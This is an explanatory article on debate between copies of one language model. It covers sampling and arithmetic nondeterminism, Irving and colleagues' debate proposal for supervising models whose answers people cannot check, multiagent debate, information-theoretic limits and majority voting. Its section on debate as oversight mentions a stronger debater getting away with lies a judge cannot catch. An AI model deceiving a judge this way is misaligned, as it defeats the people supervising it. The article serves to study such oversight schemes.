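# Debate and cross-examination between copies of one AI model: what the copies can tell each other and what sampling noise adds

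## Copies, sampling and the two kinds of debate

In a debate between copies of a language model, several running instances of one model exchange messages about a question before a person or a program settles on an answer. Researchers have proposed such exchanges to get more accurate answers and to help a person supervise a model whose work is too hard to check directly. The copies share all of their training, so whatever one has learned about chemistry or tax law, the others have learned too, and it is unclear what useful information they could exchange. They can differ only in the text they are working from and in chance events while they write.

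### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model processes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one step at which "know" had a probability of 49.75%, "have" 43.91% and "need" 3.18%, with less likely tokens sharing the rest. A run that drew "have" instead of "know" would continue from different text and might end differently.

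A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the scores of two words differ by g, the higher-scoring word is exp(g/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. Taking the figures above as the probabilities at T = 1, "know" is about 1.13 times as likely as "have". At T = 0.5 the ratio is the square of that, about 1.28, and it grows without limit as T approaches zero. "Temperature zero" is shorthand for always taking the most likely word, or greedy decoding.

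A *copy* is one running instance of a model. It has the same weights (the numbers learned in training) as every other copy, but its own prompt and random draws. Its *context* is all the text it can read when it writes, including the question, its instructions and earlier messages. *Sampling noise* is variation between answers to the same prompt caused only by the random draws.

### Two copies with the same prompt

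Suppose two copies, A and B, run at temperature zero with exact arithmetic and get the same prompt. In each round they write at the same time, and the software then adds to each copy's context its own message followed by the other copy's, with the same labels in both contexts. A short induction shows that A and B write identical messages in every round.

Both copies start with the same context. The next word depends only on the weights and the context, so both write the same first word. Their contexts still match after that word is added, so they write the same second word, and so on to the end of the message. Each copy's context then contains its own message and the other copy's identical message, so the contexts match at the start of the next round. The same argument applies to every later round.

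The exchange may still change the answer. A context that holds the same solution twice, plus a request to reconsider, is a new prompt, and the model may well revise its answer in response. But both copies make the same revision, so B is redundant, and a single copy that received its own message twice would have produced the whole transcript.

Raising the temperature does not by itself make two copies respond differently to the same prompt. The software makes its random draws with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request, so that output repeats exactly even above temperature zero. With such software, two copies given the same prompt and seed would produce the same output at any temperature,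 so they need independent draws to differ.

The copies can also be made to differ without any randomness. The designer can give them different roles, assign each an answer to defend, or give one copy evidence, such as a document, that the other lacks. The order of speaking matters too, because only the second speaker has read the other's message before writing its first one. Different evidence is the clearest case, since it gives one copy facts that the other doesn't have. It is much harder to say what the other differences can contribute, and there is an argument from information theory that they contribute nothing about the question itself.

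### Why temperature zero still varies

The induction assumed exact arithmetic, which real services do not provide. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives a simple example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ returns 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) returns 0.1.

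The lab identified batching as the main cause of the variation. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at different moments, and when two words nearly tie, which one scores higher can change. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found this explanation incomplete. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

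Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Generation took 61.5% more time with the lab's routines, and about 34% more on average with a later version by LMSYS.

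Later measurements fit this account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 next-word decisions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top word changed 62 times (0.19%). Every change was among the 4.3% of decisions where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other, meaning one word was at most about 5% more likely than the other. When they reran the texts alone, nothing changed. Even rare changes matter because a single changed word can alter everything after it. In their tests on grade-school maths problems, which used a coarser number format, 53.8% of the generated solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions until they applied a remedy.

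Hardware and software can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, which fell to zero with 32-bit arithmetic. The "know" and "have" probabilities above come from this study. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that under 1% of outputs changed when the software stayed the same, but 39% to 55% changed after a switch between two implementations of attention, the operation that relates each word to earlier ones.

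Two copies at temperature zero on an ordinary service may therefore produce different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls only the random draws, and that preventing the arithmetic differences requires batch-invariant serving. Like random draws, rounding and other people's traffic are unrelated to the question under debate. At most, the first divergence at temperature zero shows that two words were almost equally likely at that point.

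### Debate before a judge

The older of the two proposals comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their problem was supervision. People can train a system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad ones, and for hard questions they may be unable to. The proposal was to let a second system point out the flaws. In its simplest form the protocol runs as follows:

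1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them towards winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports beforehand. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. Debate is mainly a training device, and after training the model can answer questions without debating.

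Using the same weights for both debaters removes the danger that a much stronger one could get away with lies the other could not refute. The paper compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a move by AlphaZero, a much stronger player, but can ask another copy of the program for the best reply, then for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

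The original rules let the debaters choose their answers and even agree, but experiments usually force them to disagree, as the paper's own small test did. Two debaters were given an image of a handwritten digit, and one had to claim it was a different digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that received no other information. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six the debaters picked. The debaters were search procedures with full access to the judge, so the result illustrates the structure of the game but is weak evidence about arguments in language.

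### Debate for accuracy

Five years later Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, used the word for something rather different. There is no judge and nobody has to win. The aim is a better answer from the group:

1. Several copies answer the same question independently.
2. Each copy receives the others' answers, with a request to use them and give an updated answer.
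3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The group's answer is the one the copies have converged on or, in many later versions, the most frequent one.

In one example from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 gems and another 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. With three copies of a 2023 ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate, they reported 81.8% on a hundred arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among independent answers. On grade-school maths, debate scored 85.0%, a single copy 77.0% and a majority vote 81.0%, each give or take about 4 points, so the advantage over voting is much less certain there.

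In these main experiments, every copy had the same prompt and the copies updated in parallel, as the induction above assumes. With exact arithmetic and temperature zero, the three copies would have given identical first answers and agreed in every later round. Any gain from this form of debate must therefore start from random differences between the copies. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) explicitly models the first answers as random draws and concludes that a simple vote accounts for most of the improvement.

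*Cross-examination* means questioning a copy about its earlier claims to expose inconsistencies. This copy may be a *snapshot*, a debater restored to an earlier point in the debate, so its answers can't depend on what came later.

### New to whom?

Whether an exchange between copies produces anything new depends on the intended recipient. If the recipient is the other copy, a message is new in the strict sense if that copy could not have worked out the content from its own context. No message in the induction above meets this standard. With independent draws, the answer is less clear because a message may contain a line of reasoning that the other copy could have written but didn't.

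The group's final answer can improve even if no copy learns anything from the others. Choi and colleagues gave simple arithmetic problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 81.4% of them alone. A majority vote among five copies that had not seen each other's responses solved 99%.

The judge starts out knowing less than the debaters. In the digit game, both debaters could see the whole image. When one revealed a pixel, the opponent learned nothing about the digit, but the judge saw that pixel for the first time.

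## The argument that identical copies have nothing to tell each other

In its strict form, the claim that identical copies have nothing to tell each other is that a debate between two copies of a model, however long, would teach nothing about the answer to a reader who already knows the question, the model's weights and everything that follows from those weights. The proof takes only a few lines.

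### The derivation

Let Y be the true answer, X the input to the copies, W the weights, S all the random draws the software makes during the debate, and T the transcript.

*Mutual information*, written I(A;B), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists measure uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and a witness answers it correctly nine times in ten. Hearing the witness reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the testimony carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. If the witness answered by tossing a coin, the testimony would carry 0 bits.

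The relevant quantity here is I(Y;T | X,W), which is what the transcript adds for someone who already has the input and the weights. It is zero, for these reasons:

1. The input, the weights and the draws together fix the transcript, so T = f(X,W,S) for some function f.
2. The draws are independent of Y, X and W taken together. A random number generator behaves the same way whether the right answer is yes or no.
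3. Once X and W are fixed, only S can change the transcript, and S has no relation to Y. The probability of any answer given X, W and T is therefore the same as its probability given X and W.
4. Hence I(Y;T | X,W) = 0.

The rounding differences that make outputs vary at temperature zero also belong in S, as long as server traffic is unrelated to the question. Assigned roles belong in X, as long as whoever writes them does not know the answer. Adding copies or rounds makes no difference, because a longer transcript is still a function of the same three things.

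The first step fails if a copy searches the web or reads a document that is not part of X, because the transcript then also depends on what the copy found. It also fails for a debate between two different models, because the second model's weights may hold facts that the first model's weights lack. The result applies only to someone who has both X and W. A judge who knows less than the copies can learn a great deal from the same transcript.

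### The data processing inequality

A more general theorem covers cases in which one agent passes on a digest of what it has seen. Suppose that C depends on A only through B. Mathematicians write this as A → B → C and call it a Markov chain. The *data processing inequality* is the theorem that I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), so no processing of B can increase the information it carries about A. The proof adds up the information that B and C jointly carry about A in two ways:

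I(A;B) + I(A;C | B) = I(A;C) + I(A;B | C)

The second term on the left is zero, because C adds nothing for someone who has B. The last term on the right cannot be negative. A clerk can make a witness statement shorter and clearer, but the summary cannot contain more information about the crime than the statement unless the clerk knows something from elsewhere. The two sides are equal if the summary keeps everything relevant.

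Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the inequality to compare one agent with a team of agents. C is the full context available to the single agent, including its earlier reasoning, and M is the set of messages that agents in the team pass between them. The team produces M from C, possibly with some randomness, so Y → C → M is a chain and I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

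Tran and Kiela add an argument about error rates, because more information does not automatically mean fewer mistakes. They compare the lowest error rate that any prediction rule could reach using only C with the lowest that any rule could reach using only M. Someone who holds C can generate a message from it exactly as the team would and then apply the team's rule to that message, which gives the same error rate as the team. Any error rate attainable from M is therefore attainable from C, so the best rule for C does at least as well as the best rule for M.

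The proof is correct, but it compares a predictor that has the whole context with one that has only the messages. In most debates meant to improve accuracy, every copy has the question as well as the messages. When copy B reads a message that copy A generated from the same question, an ideal predictor in B's position would do equally well with or without the message, so the inequality becomes an equality. A predictor can do strictly worse only if it sees just part of the material, like a worker in a pipeline that receives a summary and never the original.

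The comparison also assumes "perfect context utilization", Tran and Kiela's term for a single agent extracting everything relevant from its context. They then relax this assumption. If the agent in effect works from a degraded version of C, the theorem still ranks C above M, but it doesn't rank the degraded version above M, because the team did not build its messages from that version. In that case, a team can beat a single agent without contradicting the theorem.

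### One agent and a debate with equal thinking budgets

Debates usually generate more text than a single answer, so comparisons between them are misleading. Tran and Kiela therefore fixed the number of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before its final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue.

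The single agent received the whole budget in one call. In the debate condition, two debaters split the budget, answered independently and then criticised each other's answers. An aggregator then gave the final answer. The averages over all four models and both question sets were as follows.

| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 |
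| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.420 |

Tran and Kiela report that neither system reasoned usefully with 100 tokens, so debate's large lead at that budget is weak evidence about reasoning. More than two-fifths of that lead came from one pairing of model and benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where debate scored 0.649 and the single agent 0.368. The single agent was ahead on average from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead was largest at 1,000 tokens and had almost vanished by 5,000.

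Individual models varied a good deal around these averages. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, the DeepSeek-based model scored 0.407 alone and 0.315 in debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.413 alone and 0.444 in debate, and it also scored higher in debate at every larger budget on MuSiQue. In their summary, Tran and Kiela say the single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget above 100 tokens.

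The Gemini results are also harder to interpret because Tran and Kiela matched only the token budgets they requested. A single Gemini call tended to stop reasoning well short of its budget, while several calls together produced more visible reasoning. When the researchers told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens rose from 0.419 to 0.455, closing most of the gap to debate's 0.470. Some of debate's advantage with this model may therefore have come from tokens that the single agent didn't use.

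The inequality is a theorem, so the experiment can't refute it, but it can test whether real models behave like an ideal reasoner. The result is ambiguous because each debater had only a share of the thinking tokens. A loss at 1,000 tokens might therefore come from shorter reasoning rather than from information lost in the messages. The shrinking gap fits this explanation, because accuracy levels off at large budgets, where a smaller share lowers it less.

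### Whether debaters lose hold of the evidence

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, May 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the same inequality to information about the evidence behind an answer, rather than about the answer itself. Let E be a set of passages that the debaters receive at the start and Oᵗ their combined output in round t. If each round depends only on the previous round's output and the weights, there is a chain E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …, and the data processing inequality gives I(E;Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E;Oᵗ). Later rounds can keep or lose information about the passages but cannot regain it.

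Shin lists four conditions for the theorem: the agents share weights, they receive the evidence once, each step depends only on the previous step's output and the weights, and the protocol treats the agents symmetrically. The inequality itself requires only that the next output be independent of E given the current output. Shin accepts that a debate between different models would face the same ceiling without outside evidence.

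The requirement fails if the software shows the evidence again in each round, as Shin states in a corollary. The next output can then draw on E directly, and the bound no longer applies. Showing the evidence only once may not satisfy the requirement either, because software for conversations with a model normally keeps earlier text in the context. A passage in the first prompt is still there when the copy writes its third message. Shin's chain describes a debate in which each round starts from a fresh prompt containing only the previous answers, so it does not cover a copy that can still see its first prompt.

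Even where the bound holds, it applies only to the latest output. A reader who keeps the whole transcript still has O⁰ and can't lose information as messages accumulate. A round that merges different outputs into one, as a vote does, need not lose information about E, although Shin claims it always does. If an output consists of the evidence and an irrelevant coin toss, deleting the coin toss merges outputs but loses no information about E.

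Shin tested the idea with GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages from research abstracts. The main measure is a support score. A language model splits each response into separate claims. Each claim's score is its similarity to the closest passage that entails it, or zero if no passage does, and the response's score is the average across its claims.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Support score |
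|---|---|---|
| One answer, no debate | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| SocraSynth, a debate in turns | 0.481 | 0.213 |
| DebateCV, another debate design | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Debate with a majority vote | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| Self-questioning without further evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Questioning against the evidence in each round | 0.482 | 0.343 |

The last row shows Shin's proposed remedy, which restores the support score but not the accuracy. In Shin's interpretation, debate mostly keeps the right verdicts, but the reasoning behind them becomes less grounded in the passages because the debaters no longer have access to E.

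The table doesn't support that explanation very well. Shin classifies self-questioning without further evidence as meeting the same closed-system conditions as the debates, yet it kept 88% of the support score, so the theorem cannot explain why the debates lost so much more. A likelier cause is what the prompts asked for, since people arguing a case write differently from people checking one, and a model that imitates them may too.

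Majority voting scored near zero simply because its output was a verdict of about 30 characters, which contains no separate claims to score. Shin correctly notes that a verdict with K possible values can carry at most log₂ K bits about the evidence, but the answer to a two-way question contains at most one bit, so a bare verdict can still be entirely correct.

The scores within the SocraSynth debate suggest the same. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.156 in round 1 to 0.125 in round 4, then rose slightly to 0.131. Shin places the first exchange of arguments between rounds 1 and 2. If these scores are comparable with the 0.349 for a single answer, most of the gap existed before the debaters had read each other's arguments. Shin doesn't claim that the support score estimates mutual information, so the earlier fall does not confirm the theorem, and the rise in the last round does not contradict it.

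Shin repeated the study on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a set based on Wikipedia. Majority voting again scored close to zero (0.0004). The drop for the SocraSynth debate was only about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. The remedy also worked with a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached a support score of 0.331. The FEVER run was not a proper test of the remedy, because the model generated its own evidence. The score also lacks a human check. Shin recruited raters to judge how well responses followed the evidence, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, and Shin dropped the planned comparison.

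### Aumann's theorem and disagreement between copies

Economists have studied a related problem since 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share a prior cannot "agree to disagree". Two people share a prior if they assign the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence. If both then update by Bayes' rule, and their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

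An example shows how agreement comes about. Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob want the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of information the other received. The card is 1, so Ann, who knows it is 1 or 2, puts the probability at 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out only 4, puts it at 1/3.

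Bob announces his number, which reveals that the card is not 4. Ann already knew that, so she stays at 1/2. Bob can now work out that Ann did not see the upper pair, because if she had, she would have known the card was 3 and moved to zero. He concludes that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2. Bob learned what Ann had observed even though they exchanged only probabilities.

Two copies with the same prompt have no such observations to exchange. Ideal reasoners in their position would agree before either wrote anything. Each copy's random draws are private, but they are independent of Y, so they give neither copy a reason to change its probability.

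In the undated draft *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models, chiefly because they have no beliefs. On this view, a model that writes "the probability of rain is 70%" has produced a likely string of words and has not reported a probability. Konigsberg considers the objection that researchers have found internal representations in models that track whether statements are true, and replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing anything. Many philosophers would dispute this, but the argument about copies does not depend on it.

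Konigsberg's second argument is closer to the derivation above. Two instances of one model with the same prompt have the same information, so any difference between their answers comes from sampling. Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement" and concludes that it carries no evidence about the proposition in question. It is evidence only about the model's output distribution.

This conclusion holds only for someone who has already worked out everything that X and W imply. For anyone else, a fact about the output distribution can be excellent evidence about the world, because a competent model's answers correlate with the truth. Konigsberg concedes part of this by allowing two uses for varied outputs. Repeated sampling can find a correct answer that one sample would probably miss, and wide variation is a sign that the question is hard or ambiguous. Konigsberg classes the first use as search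 and denies that it is "epistemic". But reading a correct answer helps a copy that has failed to find one, sometimes a great deal.

### The factors of 8051

The derivation also applies to one copy that reasons at length on its own. Its reasoning is also a function of X, W and S, so it gives zero information about Y to someone who already has X and W. Yet in Tran and Kiela's test, the single agent's average score rose from 0.290 to 0.427 as its budget grew from 100 to 5,000 tokens. Reasoning that adds zero information in this sense can still improve answers, because the measure describes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion its input and weights support, which no real copy has done.

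Suppose two copies must find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The input fixes the answer, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a message. A limited reasoner has to search. At least one factor must be below the square root of 8051, about 89.7, and there are 24 primes in that range. Copy A happens to try 83 and finds that 8051 = 83 × 97. Copy B has been trying small primes without success, but after reading A's message it can confirm the answer with a single division.

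B does not have to trust A, because it can check A's factor with one division. If A had claimed that 79 was a factor, the division would have left a remainder of 72. A's message saves B the work of trying the primes in order until it reaches 83 at the 23rd attempt. B could have done that work alone, so the message is not new in the strict sense set out earlier.

The saving can also be expressed in bits. Suppose the question states that 8051 is the product of two primes, and a copy treats the 24 candidates as equally likely until it tests them. The copy starts with log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, of uncertainty, while the ideal reasoner starts with none. Five failed divisions leave the copy with 19 candidates and about 4.2 bits. After reading A's message and doing one division, B has no uncertainty left.

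The random draws contain no information about 8051, but they determine which candidates each copy tests. One copy that tests five candidates at random has a 21% chance of finding the factor. If four copies each test five at random, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (19/24)⁴, or about 61%. Any copy that finds the factor can then tell the others.

The four copies still do worse than a single copy that tests 20 different candidates, which succeeds 83% of the time because it doesn't repeat its own attempts. The team could match this if the designer gave each copy its own list of five candidates. So for this problem, a message can help the copy that receives it even though the team has no advantage over a single copy with the same total budget.

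Factoring is a favourable case because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If the question is the date of a minor treaty and B cannot recall it, B may have no quick way to test A's answer, so A's message gives B a candidate but little reason to accept it. How much copies can tell each other therefore depends heavily on how easily the recipient can check a claim.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

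Robin Hanson studied reasoners of this kind in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A "Bayesian wannabe" would like to hold the probabilities of an ideal Bayesian but lacks the computing power, so its estimates contain errors. Hanson proved that if two wannabes agree that their estimates satisfy some easily computed consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree about an average error. That average does not depend on the state of the world, so different information about the world cannot be the root cause of their disagreement.

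Copies of one model are an especially clear case because they have the same information by construction. If A answers that the smaller factor of 8051 is 83 and B answers 89, the difference must come from what each copy did with the question. They can't both be right, so at least one has made a mistake. B could not have learned this from its own answer alone, and knowing it gives B a good reason to check. Konigsberg overlooks this use of pseudo-disagreement in claiming that it is empty.

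Xu, Zhao and colleagues gave a definition of information for limited reasoners in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reasoner is able to carry out. For each rule, take the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the rule gives to the true answer. Write H_V(Y|B) for the lowest average that any rule in V can reach with access to B, and H_V(Y) for the lowest without it. The usable information that B carries about Y is

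I_V(B→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data processing inequality can fail, because computation can put information into a form the reasoner can use. For example, decrypting a message makes it far more informative to someone who can't break the cipher, although a reasoner with unlimited computing power could get the same content from the encrypted text.

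In the factoring case, V can be the set of rules that perform one division and little else. Usable information must be averaged over many products of two primes, because for 8051 alone V would include a rule that always answers 83. Given only the product, a rule in V can test one candidate and must guess among the rest. If a message also correctly names a factor, one division is enough. The message therefore adds several bits of usable information, even though its mutual information with the answer, given the product, is zero.

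People who disagree about whether copies can inform each other mostly disagree about V. The derivation shows that copies with unlimited reasoning cannot inform each other. For a particular model, someone has to measure how much information it extracts from its context alone and how much more it extracts when it also has another copy's message.

### Copies that do better with less information

Real models don't use their context perfectly, and some of their failures are quite basic. Tran and Kiela compared Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone on MuSiQue with a pipeline of agents running the same model, each set at 1,000 thinking tokens. The pipeline answered 72 questions that the single agent missed, and the single agent answered 124 that the pipeline missed. Some of these differences are probably sampling noise. But in 9 of the 72 cases, the single agent already had the correct answer in its context,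 because it had written it in its reasoning, but left it out of its final answer.

They also damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The single agent did better than the pipeline when 30% of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the pipeline was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens gave a similar reversal. Deleting tokens did not, since the single agent had a small lead at the heaviest level, and adding irrelevant sentences left it ahead at every level. A team seems to help more when the context is misleading than when it is only incomplete or long, though these tests used a pipeline rather than a debate.

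*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a simple model of where the reversal should occur. A task has L steps and succeeds only if every step does. A single agent keeps everything it has read and written, so its context grows by k tokens per step and its chance of failing a step may rise. In a relay, each agent starts with a fresh context and a summary from the previous agent, but some information is lost at each handoff because the summary is incomplete.

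Anchan and Sen measure failure as g = −log(probability of success), which lets them add up losses over steps. If context length has no effect on g, the relay's handoffs can only add to the loss, so one agent always does at least as well. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion by assuming perfect context use.

Now suppose that each extra token of context raises g by λ, that a summary is s tokens long and that each handoff costs h. With a handoff after every step, the relay's total advantage over L steps is

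(L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h).

The first term in the second bracket grows with the length of the task, while the loss from each handoff stays the same. The relay does better when L exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk). In Anchan and Sen's illustration, an agent reconciles a ledger, with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is 21.5, so a single agent is better for ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a relay is better for longer ones.

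They tested the model on synthetic ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an ID number, so an agent needed either the earlier text or a good summary of it. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. In the relay, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent.

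Anchan and Sen ran both systems on 100 ledgers of each length. With 20 transactions, the single agent reached the correct final balance on 49% of ledgers and the relay on 64%. With 50 the figures were 4% and 18%, and with 100 they were 0% and 10%. The relay did better even though every agent in it after the first had strictly less information than the single agent had at the same point. At 100 transactions, the two systems generated almost the same amount of text, about 10,000 tokens per ledger, so extra computation does not explain the relay's advantage there. The model had predicted a crossover at about 10 transactions, but the experiment could not confirm this because all the ledgers were longer than that.

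How badly a model uses its context depends on what counts as a failure. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after varying amounts of irrelevant prose. The model gave wrong numbers about as often after 63,000 tokens (6.0%) as after 107 (5.5%). But the share of responses that left out an answer line, which an instruction much earlier in the context required, rose from zero to 25.5%. In 47 of those 51 responses, the number was correct.

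This evidence supports debate less directly than it might seem to. The relay's agents did better because they started with short contexts, and a single agent would get the same benefit by periodically clearing its context and keeping a summary. Anchan and Sen treat the second agent as incidental in such cases. Debate instead lengthens a copy's context with every message it reads.

A fresh context might still help when one copy checks another's work. A copy that reviews an answer in the context where it wrote it may repeat its own mistake. Anchan and Sen hypothesize that a reviewer with a fresh context would share fewer of the original errors, even though it has no new facts. They propose testing this by giving the same reviewing prompt to one copy in the original context and another in a fresh context, then comparing how many errors each catches.

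## What sampling the same model many times adds

Several copies can improve on one copy's answer without exchanging messages. In *majority voting*, the copies answer the same question independently and a program returns the most frequent answer. Researchers call this self-consistency when each copy reasons step by step and the program counts only the final answers. According to *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026), the original version of self-consistency raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks.

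The random draws contain information about the model, though still none about the truth. The question and the weights fix a probability for every answer the model might give. Even if the right answer has the highest probability, a single draw can miss it, while many draws show which answer comes up most often. Someone could in principle calculate each answer's probability from the weights, but that would mean summing over every line of reasoning that ends in that answer, and there are far too many to add up. Voting estimates these probabilities from a sample.

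Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, does not reliably find the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 40% of the time and with methods B and C 30% of the time each. Method A always leads to the answer 12, and the other two always lead to 15. Greedy decoding picks method A and answers 12 every time, although 15 has a total probability of 60%. A majority vote among many samples returns 15. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that majority voting converges on the answer with the highest total probability as the number of samples grows.

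### Five votes between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each draw is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote among five draws is right if at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, of exactly four 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and of all five 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the vote is right 68.3% of the time. With 21 draws it is right 82.6% of the time, and with 101 draws about 98%.

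Taking a majority vote over more draws makes the answer the model gives most often more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. If each draw is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 31.7% of the time with five draws and about 2% of the time with 101.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of two more votes. If q is the chance that one draw is right, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the accuracy by

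C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [q(1 − q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two more votes can change the outcome only if the existing votes split as evenly as an odd number allows. The last factor is positive when q is above 1/2 and negative when it is below, so on any one question extra votes always push in the same direction. Going from three votes to five at q = 0.6 adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2, or about 3.5 percentage points.

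### More than two answers

When there are several possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. Suppose each sample is right 40% of the time and the remaining 60% is split equally among three wrong answers. A vote of five samples, with ties broken at random, then picks the right answer 50.9% of the time. With only one possible wrong answer, it would do so 31.7% of the time.

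Choi and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. Let K be the number of possible answers, θ₁ the probability that a copy gives the right answer and θ₂ the probability of the most likely wrong one. The margin is Δ = θ₁ − θ₂, and the theorem assumes that it is positive. If the number of copies N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with its probability. If the differences, summed over all the answers, are less than Δ, the right answer must have the most votes. A standard inequality then limits how often the sum is Δ or more.

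The condition on N is strict. In the example with four answers, K = 4 and Δ = 0.2, so the theorem applies only with more than 100 copies. It guarantees 63% accuracy with 400 copies and 99% with 1,000. With five copies and four answers, Δ would have to exceed 0.89, and a single draw would then almost always be right.

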